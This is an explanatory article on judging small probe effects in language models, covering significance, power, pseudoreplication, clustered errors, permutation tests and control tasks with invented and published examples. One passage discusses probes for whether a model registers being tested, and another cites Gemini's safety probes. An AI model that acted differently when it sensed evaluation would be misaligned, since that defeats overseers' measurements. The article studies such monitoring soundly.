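# Judging small probe effects in seven language models: significance, multiple comparisons and replication

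## What a probe measures and what its p-value says

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out whether that activity carries some piece of information. The network is often a language model, which produces text by predicting it piece by piece. The information can be anything people can label, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, a statement is true, or a request is harmful. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to work from around 2015, when researchers wanted a way to look inside otherwise opaque networks. Probes now also have practical uses. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work behind the probes that Google runs on its Gemini model to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

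Many probing studies report small effects, such as a probe that beats guessing by two or four percentage points in perhaps half a dozen models, with some p-values below 0.05. Judging such a result takes only elementary statistics, but it also requires close attention to what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

### From activations to an accuracy

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. A layer's output numbers are called its activations, and the activations for one token form a vector. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, probed seven models whose vectors have between 768 and 4,096 entries.

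Belinkov writes the model as a function *f*, the input as *x*, and the activations at layer *l* as *f_l*(*x*). The probe is a second function, *g*, that predicts the property of interest from *f_l*(*x*). Training changes *g* but not *f*. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) set the weights in about the simplest way. They use the difference between the average activations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A new sentence counts as grammatical if its activations point towards the grammatical side of that difference.

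One reason to keep the probe simple is that a flexible classifier can memorise its training examples, and its score then reflects the classifier more than the model. Even a linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly without learning anything general. The relevant measure is therefore held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples not used in training. When Li and Kim train and test on the same kind of sentence, they typically fit the probe to 1,600 sentences and score it on the remaining 400.

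A probe's accuracy means little without the chance level, which is the score a guesser could get without access to the activations. If half the answers are "yes" and half "no", the chance level is 50%. If 90% of the answers are "no", always guessing "no" scores 90%, so an accuracy of 91% is barely better than chance.

### Seven invented models

The data in this table are invented. A researcher trains one probe on each of seven language models, A to G, at a single layer she chose before seeing any results. She tests every probe on the same 1,000 held-out prompts, 500 labeled "yes" and 500 labeled "no".

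| Model | Correct out of 1,000 | Accuracy | Points above chance | z | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 534 | 53.4% | 3.4 | 2.15 | 0.016 |
| B | 529 | 52.9% | 2.9 | 1.84 | 0.033 |
| C | 521 | 52.1% | 2.1 | 1.33 | 0.092 |
| D | 538 | 53.8% | 3.8 | 2.41 | 0.008 |
| E | 512 | 51.2% | 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.224 |
| F | 541 | 54.1% | 4.1 | 2.59 | 0.005 |
| G | 524 | 52.4% | 2.4 | 1.52 | 0.064 |

The fourth column gives the effect size, which is how large the effect is in units someone might care about. All seven probes perform above chance, by 2.8 points on average, and four of the seven p-values are below 0.05.

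The last two columns depend on a null hypothesis, a precise statement of "no effect" against which to test the result. Here it is that each probe has a one-in-two chance of being right on each prompt, independently of all the other prompts. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A single score then has variance 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the average of 1,000 independent scores has variance 0.25/1000. The square root of that is the standard error:

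√(0.25/1000) = 0.0158, or 1.58 percentage points.

The standard error measures how much an accuracy would typically vary if the researcher repeated the test with fresh prompts. Dividing each effect by its standard error gives z, the number of standard errors between the result and chance. For model A, z is 3.4/1.58 = 2.15. Under the null hypothesis, z follows a bell curve very closely, and 1.6% of the area under that curve lies above 2.15. That share is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis holds.

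These p-values are one-sided, because they count only results above chance as extreme. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, consider that appropriate when the question has a direction, as "does the probe beat chance?" does, but they want researchers to state the choice, since most readers expect two-sided values. A two-sided test doubles every p-value here, raising B's to 0.066 and leaving only three of the seven below 0.05. The researcher therefore has to choose the test before seeing the results.

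The table does not support the conclusion that A, B, D and F have the information and C, E and G lack it. The reason is power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size. With 1,000 prompts, a probe's accuracy must reach about 52.6% for p to fall below 0.05. A probe with a true accuracy of 53% will reach that about 60% of the time, which is below the 80% that *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives as the usual standard. Seven models with exactly the same three-point effect would produce 4.2 significant results on average, so a split of four against three is what we would expect if the models did not differ at all. Greenland and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary drug trials. Both find a difference of exactly 3, but their standard errors are 2 and 1, so their p-values are 0.13 and 0.003. Anyone who sorted the trials by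 significance would report a conflict, even though both found the same difference.

Published tables can look much like this one. Roy and colleagues asked whether a probe predicts a model's factual errors better just before the answer begins than four tokens into it. Across their seven models, two p-values were below 0.05 (0.012 and 0.038), one was just above it (0.054), and the other four ranged from 0.596 to 0.989. They call the pattern suggestive, which seems fair. But none of the results survives a correction for seven tests, which requires a p-value below 0.05/7 ≈ 0.007, so they are mistaken in saying that one does.

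### What the p-value leaves open

In 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) issued a formal statement on p-values because it was concerned that researchers often misread them. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar) sets out six principles, and most of them apply directly to the probe results from the seven models.

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot be the probability that the hypothesis is true or that chance alone produced the data. F's p-value of 0.005 does not mean that there is a 0.5% chance that F's activations lack the information. The statistician Gelman points out that chance alone routinely puts a result about one standard error from zero, yet someone who read one-sided p-values as probabilities would take such a result as 5-to-1 odds in favour of a real effect. The same reading would give a 78% probability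 that the activations of model E, with 512 right answers out of 1,000, contain the information.

A p-value also doesn't measure how large or important an effect is. A probe with 50.5% accuracy on 100,000 prompts gets p = 0.0008. A probe with 58% accuracy on 100 prompts gets p = 0.055, although its estimated effect is sixteen times as large. Probing datasets do vary this much in size. Zhu and colleagues found that those in common collections range from a few hundred examples to more than 100,000.

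The ASA also advised against basing a conclusion on whether p passes a threshold. In the invented table, B is "significant" and G is not, although their results differ by five prompts out of a thousand. The ASA also asked researchers to disclose every analysis they ran, including those that found nothing.

Statisticians still disagree about what should follow. A 2019 editorial in one of the ASA's journals urged researchers to drop the phrase "statistically significant", while another group wanted to keep thresholds but tighten the usual one from 0.05 to 0.005 (Matthews, 2026). A task force answered the editorial in a statement calling p-values, properly used, "important tools that should not be abandoned" (American Statistical Association, 2021). Of the seven models, only F comes near the 0.005 threshold, and only in a one-sided test.

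Greenland and colleagues stress, more than most textbooks do, that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once. For probing, this matters more than disputes over thresholds. A small p-value indicates that the data fit badly with the combination of a true accuracy of 50%, independent prompts, and an analysis that was not chosen for its result. It doesn't show which of these assumptions has failed.

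### Why three points can matter, and how easily they arise

A probe with a three-point effect is useless as a detector. Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful and that a probe is right 53% of the time on harmful and harmless requests alike. Out of a million requests, it would flag about 470,000, of which only 530 would be harmful, and it would miss the other 470 harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues' probes have to meet a much stricter standard. Because harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble ordinary defensive ones, Kramár and colleagues give the most weight to false alarms on innocent traffic when they set their probes' thresholds. Even a much stronger signal may not be worth using. For the model Pythia-6.9B, Roy and colleagues' probe ranked a right and a wrong answer in the order the label required 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's own confidence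 in its output, which takes almost no computation, ranked them correctly 76% of the time.

Even a small effect can show that a model's activations contain information related to the label, though it cannot show more than that. If they contained none, no probe could reliably beat 50%, so a true accuracy of 53% is enough. Neuroscientists who decode brain scans face the same limit, and *Decoding the Brain* criticizes the common step from "information is latent in this activity" to "the brain represents it here". Belinkov similarly warns that a probe is trained separately from the language model, and that its success does not show whether the model uses the information the probe found. Roy and colleagues tried to correct factual errors in seven models by pushing activations along the direction their probes had picked out, but this corrected no errors in any of them. They note that a better-designed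 intervention might have done more.

A small flaw in the test can produce a three-point gain as easily as a small real effect can. If 60 of the 1,000 test prompts contain an accidental giveaway, or also appear in the training set, a probe can get those 60 right, guess on the other 940, and score 53%. Some giveaways have much larger effects. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a probe that predicted which prompts would draw an unusual kind of response from a model with 70 billion parameters. An identical probe on a far smaller model, which never gave such responses, still reached 72%, because those prompts were more ambiguous than the others. To guard against small artefacts, Li and Kim ran probes at a point in the sentence where grammatical and ungrammatical versions do not yet differ in grammaticality, and saw scores stray from the baseline by up to 2.6 points. They decided to count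 a probe as successful only if its result was significant and beat the baseline by at least five points, a standard that none of the seven invented probes would meet.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates errors of estimation, such as variation between runs or uncorrected multiple tests, from a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made about it. The invented table is open to both kinds, in five ways:

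- Prompts that share a template or a topic tend to go right or wrong together, in which case 1,000 prompts carry less evidence than 1,000 independent ones and the true standard error exceeds 1.58 points.
- Fifty per cent may be too low a bar, since the wording of the prompts, or even a network with random weights, can lift a probe above it.
- The researcher may have tried other layers, settings or models and left them out, and p-values that ignore such a search are too small.
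- A second run with a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training data, might shift an accuracy by as much as the whole effect.
- Models that share training data or a developer may share their quirks too, so that seven agreeing results count for fewer than seven.

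## Fixing the claim and deciding what counts as one observation

The p-values in the invented table all assume 1,000 independent observations per model. Whether that number is right depends on what the researcher wants to conclude, so she has to choose her claim before she can check her standard errors. Suppose all her prompts belong to one task, judging whether a statement about geography is true. She wrote them by filling each of 50 sentence templates with 20 sets of names, so "Paris is the capital of France" is one of 20 variants of "X is the capital of Y". Her table might then support any of four claims.

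| Claim | Unit of inference | How many she has |
|---|---|---|
| The probes beat guessing on these prompts in these models | Prompt | 1,000 |
| They would beat guessing on new prompts of the same kind | Template | 50 |
| They would beat guessing on other tasks | Task | 1 |
| Similar probes would beat guessing in other models | Model | 7 |

The unit of inference is whatever counts as one independent observation. For the claim about these particular prompts, her original p-values are fine.

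But hardly anyone cares about only one list of prompts. If she claims that the probe would work on new prompts of the same kind, she needs to know how much the result would change if she wrote the whole set again, with new templates as well as new names. A probe that does well on one statement about capitals will probably do well on the other 19, so she has something closer to 50 observations than 1,000. If her claim covers other tasks, she has a sample of one, and she can't learn how much accuracy varies between tasks by adding geography prompts. If it covers other models, she has at most seven observations.

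Published studies can have a very large sample for one claim and almost none for another. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, asked five models to list animals and ran 100 random seeds for every model and layer they studied. All five models gave lower probabilities to the next word just before they switched from one category of animal to another (p < 0.0001 in each). Every run used the same short prompt, so although the result is strong evidence about how these models list animals when asked in those words, it is only one case of "semantic search". They also changed how often the models switched by altering their activations, which makes the finding about animals more convincing but doesn't show whether it holds for other kinds of list.

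*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) matches its claim to its unit of observation better. It asks whether the right answer can be read from a model's activations when the model gives a wrong one. It tests 500 factual questions in each of eight models and treats each question as one observation, which suits a claim about those eight models and further questions of the same type. Results for questions about the same relation, such as who wrote a book, might still be correlated.

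### Fixed and random effects

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described this problem in experiments on language, calling it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". In a typical experiment, volunteers respond to two types of words and researchers compare their reaction times. Researchers treated the volunteers as a sample from a larger population, but analysed the words as if no others existed. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) recounts Clark's point that words have idiosyncrasies just as people do. If one list happens to contain a few unusually easy words, adding volunteers will produce ever smaller p-values for a difference caused by those particular words rather than by their type.

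A fixed effect would stay the same if someone repeated the experiment. A random effect comes from things the researcher sampled, so a repeat would involve different ones. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue that language materials are nearly always random effects, because there are too many possible sentences to list. A researcher may still treat her prompts as fixed, but then her conclusion covers only those prompts.

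Three years after Clark's paper, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only among people, or only among words, could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. They also found that Clark's own remedy, a combined test statistic, could be very conservative when the words barely differed, since allowing for variation that isn't there makes real effects harder to detect.

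Barr and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment on seven cats. Over 28 days, each cat gets one recipe in the morning and another in the evening on its own day of the week, which produces 56 measurements. An ordinary t-test gives p = 0.09, but it treats the measurements as 56 independent observations when they come from only seven cats. Testing both recipes on each cat does help, because comparing each cat with itself removes differences in how much the cats eat overall. But cats also differ in which recipe they prefer, and this variation doesn't cancel, so if these seven happen to prefer tuna, serving them more meals won't show what other cats like.

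Statisticians call the first kind of variation a random intercept and the second a random slope. Barr and colleagues found that analyses with intercepts alone can have "catastrophically high" false-positive rates when slopes vary too. The same applies when a researcher compares an activation probe with a simpler classifier on the same templates. Some templates are hard for both, and that shared difficulty cancels out when she takes the difference in their scores. But the difference may vary from template to template, and her standard error has to include that variation.

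Researchers disagree about whether to treat models as fixed or random, largely because they are making different claims. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares six models, treating models as fixed and questions as random, which is the right choice for asking which of those six would do best on new questions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) similarly advises basing inference on the independent items, not on the few models tested. *GYROval* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of cultural values, argues instead that ranking models requires treating each model as a cluster of related measurements. This means sampling models, which is necessary for a claim about models in general.

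Treating models as fixed doesn't justify averaging them without looking at each one. *DEPART* (2026) examined how seven models' performance in a language depends on the number of tokens its words are split into. The relationship was positive in some models and negative in others, so a pooled estimate was near zero.

### What 1,000 related prompts are worth

Pseudoreplication means counting dependent measurements as if they were independent. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert introduced the term in 1984. Survey statisticians have a simple formula for how much the dependence reduces the precision of an estimate.

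Let σ² be the variance of a single right-or-wrong score and m the number of variants per template. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the scores of two variants of the same template. The total score for one template is a sum of m scores, and its variance contains one σ² for each score plus one ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

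Independent scores would give just mσ². The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the amount by which dependence multiplies the variance. With 20 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, it is

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9.

The 1,000 prompts therefore carry as much information as 1,000/2.9 ≈ 345 independent ones. The standard error grows by √2.9, from 1.58 to 2.69 percentage points. For model A, z falls from 2.15 to 3.4/2.69 = 1.26, and p rises from 0.016 to about 0.10. The other models fare no better:

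| Model | p with 1,000 independent prompts | p with an effective 345 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.016 | 0.103 |
| B | 0.033 | 0.141 |
| C | 0.092 | 0.218 |
| D | 0.008 | 0.079 |
| E | 0.224 | 0.328 |
| F | 0.005 | 0.064 |
| G | 0.064 | 0.186 |

None of the seven p-values is now below 0.05, although the accuracies haven't changed. The effect may still exist. A probe now needs an accuracy of about 54.4% to reach significance, and one with a true accuracy of 53% will do so only about 30% of the time, compared with 60% before.

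In this example, a correlation of 0.1 means that a probe's true accuracy varies between templates with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.25) = 0.158, or about 16 percentage points, which seems quite plausible to me for real prompts. Even a smaller correlation would matter here, because Model A's p-value rises above 0.05 at a correlation of about 0.04, and Model F's at about 0.08.

The formula also shows that adding templates helps more than adding variants. Doubling either one gives 2,000 prompts, but doubling the templates raises the effective number from 345 to 690, while doubling the variants per template raises it only to 408. With 50 templates and a correlation of 0.1, the prompts can't be equivalent to more than 50/0.1 = 500 independent ones, however many variants each template has.

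Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a more extreme case in probes for signs that a model registers being tested. Researchers build these probes by comparing activations on prompts that announce an evaluation with those on prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six wordings of each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs, and kept the task text identical throughout. Across four models from one family, three of the pairs gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82 between model size and probe score. Depending on which pair they used, a researcher could have concluded that larger models show more of this signal or less of it.

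Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Noël calculated how reliably the method ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one pair of wordings and one set of test items, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise this only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. These figures depend on how varied the 36 pairs were, and four models are very few for estimating how much models differ. Still, the results of two published studies that disagree about the effect of size both fall within the range Noël obtained, so the variety of the pairs isn't obviously unrealistic.

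### Clustered standard errors

Calculating the design effect requires a value for the correlation, which the researcher rarely knows in advance. A clustered standard error estimates the dependence from the scores. It treats each template as a cluster and measures how much the template totals differ from what the overall accuracy predicts.

Model A's probe is right 53.4% of the time, so a template with 20 variants should produce 10.68 right answers on average. If one template has 14, its excess is 3.32, and the square of that is about 11. The researcher squares the excess for each of the 50 templates, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of prompts. In symbols, where s is the score on one prompt and s̄ is the overall average:

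SE = (1/n) × √[Σ over templates (Σ over variants (s − s̄))²].

If the variants were independent, the squares would average about 20 × 0.25 = 5, and the formula would give the usual 1.58 points. With a correlation of 0.1, the squares average about 14.5, which gives 2.69 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for ordinary tests of language models and reports how much it changes the standard error. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, 1.88 times on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. If all clusters within a test are the same size, the design effect formula gives correlations of roughly 0.54, 0.28 and 0.09 for these ratios. These are correlations between a model's answers rather than a probe's,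 so we can't use them to predict the correlation in a probing study, but they suggest that 0.1 is not an extreme assumption.

The method tends to underestimate the error when there are only a few clusters. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 and notes that with 11 to 20 clusters, a nominal 5% test produces false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Fifty templates just meet this minimum, but seven models are far too few.

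*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists what counts as one observation for each of its measurements. One measurement has 670 rows of data but only 52 independent prompts. The appendix describes an exception, where the analysis counts 195 rows as separate observations even though they come from 75 groups of related prompts. I think more papers should include such a list, because without one it can be hard to tell what the sample size was.

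An alternative to the formula is to resample whole templates. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, did this to re-examine a well-known result about mathematical reasoning. The original researchers had taken 100 school mathematics problems and produced 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. They reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the variants, which they took as a sign that the models' reasoning was limited. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the models, fitted a statistical model that gave each template its own difficulty, and repeated the fit 2,000 times on random draws of complete templates.

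Only eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, even before any correction for testing 20 models. The variants also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed significance for half of those eight. The other 12 results don't show that those models did as well on the variants as on the originals, since 100 templates may be too few to detect a small drop. The 5,000 variants provided much less evidence about each model than 5,000 independent questions would have.

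### Tasks as the unit: knowledge and reasoning in five models

Clustered standard errors widen the uncertainty around a score, but they can't correct a score that is too high because related examples appear in both the training set and the test set. The researcher therefore has to choose the right unit both when she splits the data and when she calculates the p-value.

In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (October 2026), Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad asked whether activations distinguish questions that mainly require knowledge from questions that mainly require reasoning. They tested five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters: OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and 27B, and Gemma 4 31B. The questions came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams. Eight subjects, including anatomy and world history,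 represented knowledge, and eight others, including formal logic and college physics, represented reasoning. Each model received 100 questions per subject, or 1,600 in total, but all the questions in a subject share one label, so the sample size for a claim about knowledge and reasoning in general is 16.

They read the activations at the last token of each prompt, at three points in every layer. For each of these sites, they divided the squared distance between the two groups' average activations by the spread within the groups, then chose the site with the highest ratio. They then trained linear probes on some subjects and tested them on subjects left out of training.

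To compute the p-value, the researchers shuffled the labels of whole subjects, trying all 12,870 ways to divide 16 subjects into two groups of eight. For each division, they chose the best site again, rebuilt the training and test sets, and obtained new probe scores. The p-value is the share of divisions that score at least as high as the real one. Because they chose the site again each time, the p-value accounts for their having picked the best of many sites. The number of subjects limits how small the p-value can get. Swapping the names of the two groups leaves the score unchanged, so the minimum with 16 subjects is 2/12,870, or about 0.00016. With ten subjects, it would be 0.008.

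Their probes passed this test in all five models. They measured performance with macro-F1, which averages over the two categories and is about 0.5 for guessing. The probes scored between 0.78 and 0.81, with p-values from 0.0016 to 0.0042. So a probe can predict from the activations which group an unfamiliar subject belongs to.

The wording of the questions allows nearly the same prediction, since a classifier that saw only the frequencies of short letter sequences in the prompt reached 0.755. When Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad reduced activations and text to the same number of features and used the same kind of probe on both, the activations did better by only 0.017 to 0.070. None of these gains was significant, with p-values from 0.18 to 0.44. No model kept the same chosen site across three different sets of tasks.

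The most useful part of the study for anyone planning a probe experiment is a deliberately meaningless control. They divided the same 16 subjects alphabetically, so that the two groups had no intended difference in content, and analysed OLMo's activations in two ways:

| | Naive analysis | Task holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test sets | Questions from every subject in both | Complete subjects held out |
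| Labels shuffled across | Individual questions | Complete subjects |
| Macro-F1 | 0.802 | 0.574 |
| p-value | 0.0001 | 0.228 |

The naive probe can score well by recognising the subject. After training on anatomy questions labelled "group one", it can give the same label to other anatomy questions. Shuffling the labels of individual questions removes this shortcut from the shuffled data, because each subject then has a mixture of both labels. The real score is therefore higher than every shuffled score, which gives the smallest p-value that 9,999 shuffles can produce. But the probe has learned nothing about the alphabetical groups that would help it with a new subject.

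The study's negative results also call for caution. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad checked their method's sensitivity by adding an artificial signal to OLMo's activations. They shifted one arbitrary group of subjects relative to another along ten random directions, at a fixed site, and ran a version of the probe that first removes whatever the prompt text predicts. The test detected none of the ten at shifts of 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations, and five at 4 standard deviations. When they instead added the signal as an extra candidate site and repeated the whole comparison with prompt text, the procedure never selected that site or detected the signal, even at the largest shift.

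They conclude that their null results can't exclude moderate effects, and if anything this is an understatement. If two groups differ by two standard deviations along a known direction, and the values follow a bell curve, a simple threshold sorts about 84% of examples correctly, which most people would call a large effect. The comparison with prompt text also had limited precision. Under shuffled labels, a gain had to exceed roughly 0.11 to 0.13 to be among the top 5%, so a true gain of 0.05 would usually have gone unnoticed. The study found no evidence of a knowledge-versus-reasoning signal beyond the wording of the prompts, but with 16 subjects it would probably have missed a modest one.

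### Writing the claim down first

Before looking at any results, the researcher should write down her claim, unit of inference, primary layer and primary statistic. In the invented study, the claim might be that linear probes in models A to G score above 50% on statements from new templates. The unit would be the template, the layer would be the one she had already chosen, and the statistic would be held-out accuracy with a clustered standard error and a one-sided test. Because the claim is about new templates, no template can appear in both the training set and the test set.

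Barr and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey's view that most confirmatory studies need "a single main question". Tukey counted the analysis as part of specifying that question. This matters because a researcher who has seen the scores can nearly always defend the choice that gives the better result.

A plan has to be more detailed than the methods section of a typical paper. Noël implemented one published probing method in 12 ways, all consistent with its description. They differed in details such as which layers to consider and whether to cut off long prompts. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single source. So I would treat the analysis code as part of the plan and test it beforehand on data not used in the final result.

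Thresholds belong in the plan too. In the study of knowledge and reasoning, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad set theirs at 0.01 before they summarised the main results. After they removed what the prompt text could predict from the activations, the five p-values ranged from 0.012 to 0.066. None passes at 0.01, while four of the five would pass at 0.05. With the freedom to choose afterwards, one could report either "no model" or "most models" from the same numbers. (A correction for testing five models would in this case leave none below 0.05.)

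Preregistration means depositing such a plan in a public, dated record before seeing the results, so that outsiders can check what the researcher decided in advance. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad froze their plan in a file but didn't preregister it, so readers have to take their word for the order of events. This is no reason to suspect them, but a public record would have taken little effort and settled the question.

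If a researcher's plan wrongly treats 1,000 prompts as 1,000 independent observations, preregistering it won't correct the p-values. Preregistration also offers weaker protection in probing than in a drug trial, because anyone can download an open model and try the analysis before registering it. Using new templates written after registration would help. The researcher can still explore other layers and statistics, as long as she reports them as exploration and tests anything promising on fresh data.

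## Choosing what the probe must beat

So far the researcher has compared every probe with 50%, which rules out only guessing. A probe can still gain a few points by recognising a word such as "France" if it appears more often in her true statements than in her false ones. Her plan therefore has to name a comparison, and each possible comparison addresses a different alternative explanation for the probe's accuracy.

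| The probe must beat | What this rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commoner answer | Unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" | Luck, memorising, wording |
| The same probe on shuffled labels | Luck | Wording, or anything else that goes with the label |
| The same probe on arbitrary labels tied to words | A flexible probe that memorises | Wording |
| The same probe on untrained networks | Information that survives in any network of this design | Wording cues that training made easier to read |
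| A classifier that sees only the prompt text | Simple wording cues | Subtler wording cues |
| The model's confidence in its output | A signal available more cheaply from the output | Whether the model uses the information |

### Majority class and shuffled labels

Always giving the more common answer, or majority class, scores 50% in the invented data, but it would score 58% in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, where the labels split 42 to 58. That study therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so that guessing scores 50%. Many probing papers use AUROC for the same reason. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" example higher than a randomly chosen "no" example, and it is 0.5 for guessing, however rare "yes" is.

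Neither measure accounts for luck. A permutation test does, by showing how well the same procedure scores when the labels mean nothing. The researcher shuffles the labels, retrains the probe, records its score and repeats this B times. Then

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

Suppose she does this 999 times for model F, and five of the shuffled probes reach F's 54.1%. The p-value is then (5 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.006, close to the 0.005 she got from the standard error.

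The added 1 counts the real labelling. If the labels don't matter, the real labelling is another random arrangement, and its score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1. It comes first with probability 1/(B + 1), so the smallest possible p-value is 0.048 for B = 20 and 0.0099 for B = 100. Leaving out the 1 would give p = 0 whenever the real score came first. In *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), Phipson and Smyth estimate that this omission makes most published permutation p-values too small by about 1/B. They are most concerned about researchers who then correct for multiple tests, because multiplying zero by the number of tests still gives zero.

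Many identical p-values in a table usually mean that every result has reached the smallest p-value the test can produce. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) tested five sets of text representations with 200 shuffles each and obtained 0.00498, or 1/201, for all five. Each real score beat all 200 of its shuffled scores, but these p-values can't show whether the evidence was equally strong in the five cases.

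How to shuffle the labels depends on where they vary, which is why Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad shuffled the labels of whole subjects. Neuroscientists also face this problem when brain recordings fall into hidden subgroups, because a classifier can use the subgroups to beat chance even if the two conditions don't differ. A study summarised in BCCN Munich's *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data* kept false positives at the intended rate by shuffling in blocks. If each geography template has ten true and ten false variants, the researcher can shuffle within templates. A probe that beats those shuffles would show that the activations carry information about the label in at least some of her templates. A claim about new templates still needs the clustered standard error, which gave F a p-value of 0.064.

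The shuffled analysis also has to repeat every choice made in the real one, such as picking the best layer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used probes to predict whether four models would answer medical questions correctly. With shuffled labels, AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers but reached up to 0.622 at the best layer. The real probes scored between 0.71 and 0.77, above both figures. A real probe that scored 0.60 at its best layer would be well above the shuffled average but still below the highest score that shuffled labels produced.

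Shuffling the labels breaks every link between prompts and labels, including links through wording. A probe that only detects the word "France" will therefore beat copies trained on shuffled labels if that word is correlated with the real labels.

### Chance results in small samples

A probe tested on a small sample can score far from 50% even when there is no signal. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, generated 100 sets of random noise, divided each into two arbitrary classes and trained three standard kinds of classifier on them. With fewer than 100 examples, some accuracies reached 70%. They also calculated that, for p < 0.05 with independent examples, accuracy must exceed 70% with 20 examples, 62.5% with 40, 58% with 100 and 53.6% with 500.

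Combrisson and Jerbi tested their classifiers with cross-validation, a common method for small data sets. The researcher divides the examples into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. Combrisson and Jerbi found that changing the number of parts, or repeating the procedure with new divisions, did almost nothing to reduce the variation between noise data sets. Holding out one example at a time increased that variation.

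Cross-validation can also push scores below chance. Suppose a classifier ignores the activations and always gives the more common answer in its training set. If there are ten "yes" and ten "no" examples and the researcher holds out one at a time, the classifier scores 0 out of 20. This is because holding out a "yes" leaves nine "yes" and ten "no" examples, so the classifier answers "no", and holding out a "no" makes it answer "yes".

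Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, describe a milder form of this in linear classifiers. When the held-out examples of a class lie slightly above the class average, the remaining ones must lie slightly below it. If the two classes are nearly identical, this can reverse their order in the training data, so the classifier learns the wrong direction for the held-out examples. The neuroscientist Jo Etzel worked through a case in a blog post on the paper, *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience* (2016). She drew 12 examples of each class from two barely different bell curves and held out four of each. The classifier trained on the rest labeled one of the eight held-out examples correctly.

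The resulting scores are lopsided, with a few far below chance and the most common score above it. Most of the seven small cross-validated probes could therefore score above 50% even with little or no real effect, so counting how many beat 50% would be misleading. Jamalabadi and colleagues recommend reporting p-values from randomisation tests. Etzel agrees, but she questions how they did the shuffling because their null distributions have an odd shape.

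With cross-validation, a p-value calculated from the standard error can be too small, because the training sets overlap and the scores aren't independent. Combrisson and Jerbi found that a formula assuming independence and a permutation test gave similar thresholds on their noise data, with the permutation test slightly stricter, but they cite simulations in which the formula gave wrong results below about 100 examples. Teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health recommend a permutation test when cross-validation is used and the formula when it isn't. The invented study avoids this problem because it has a separate test set of 1,000 prompts.

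### Control tasks

A flexible probe can score well by memorising which words go with which labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes took activations from ELMo, an early language model, as input and labelled each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. For comparison, the researchers created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and keeping that label wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can learn them only word by word. Ordinary shuffling doesn't test for memorisation because it gives the same word different labels in different places, which leaves no consistent pairing to memorise.

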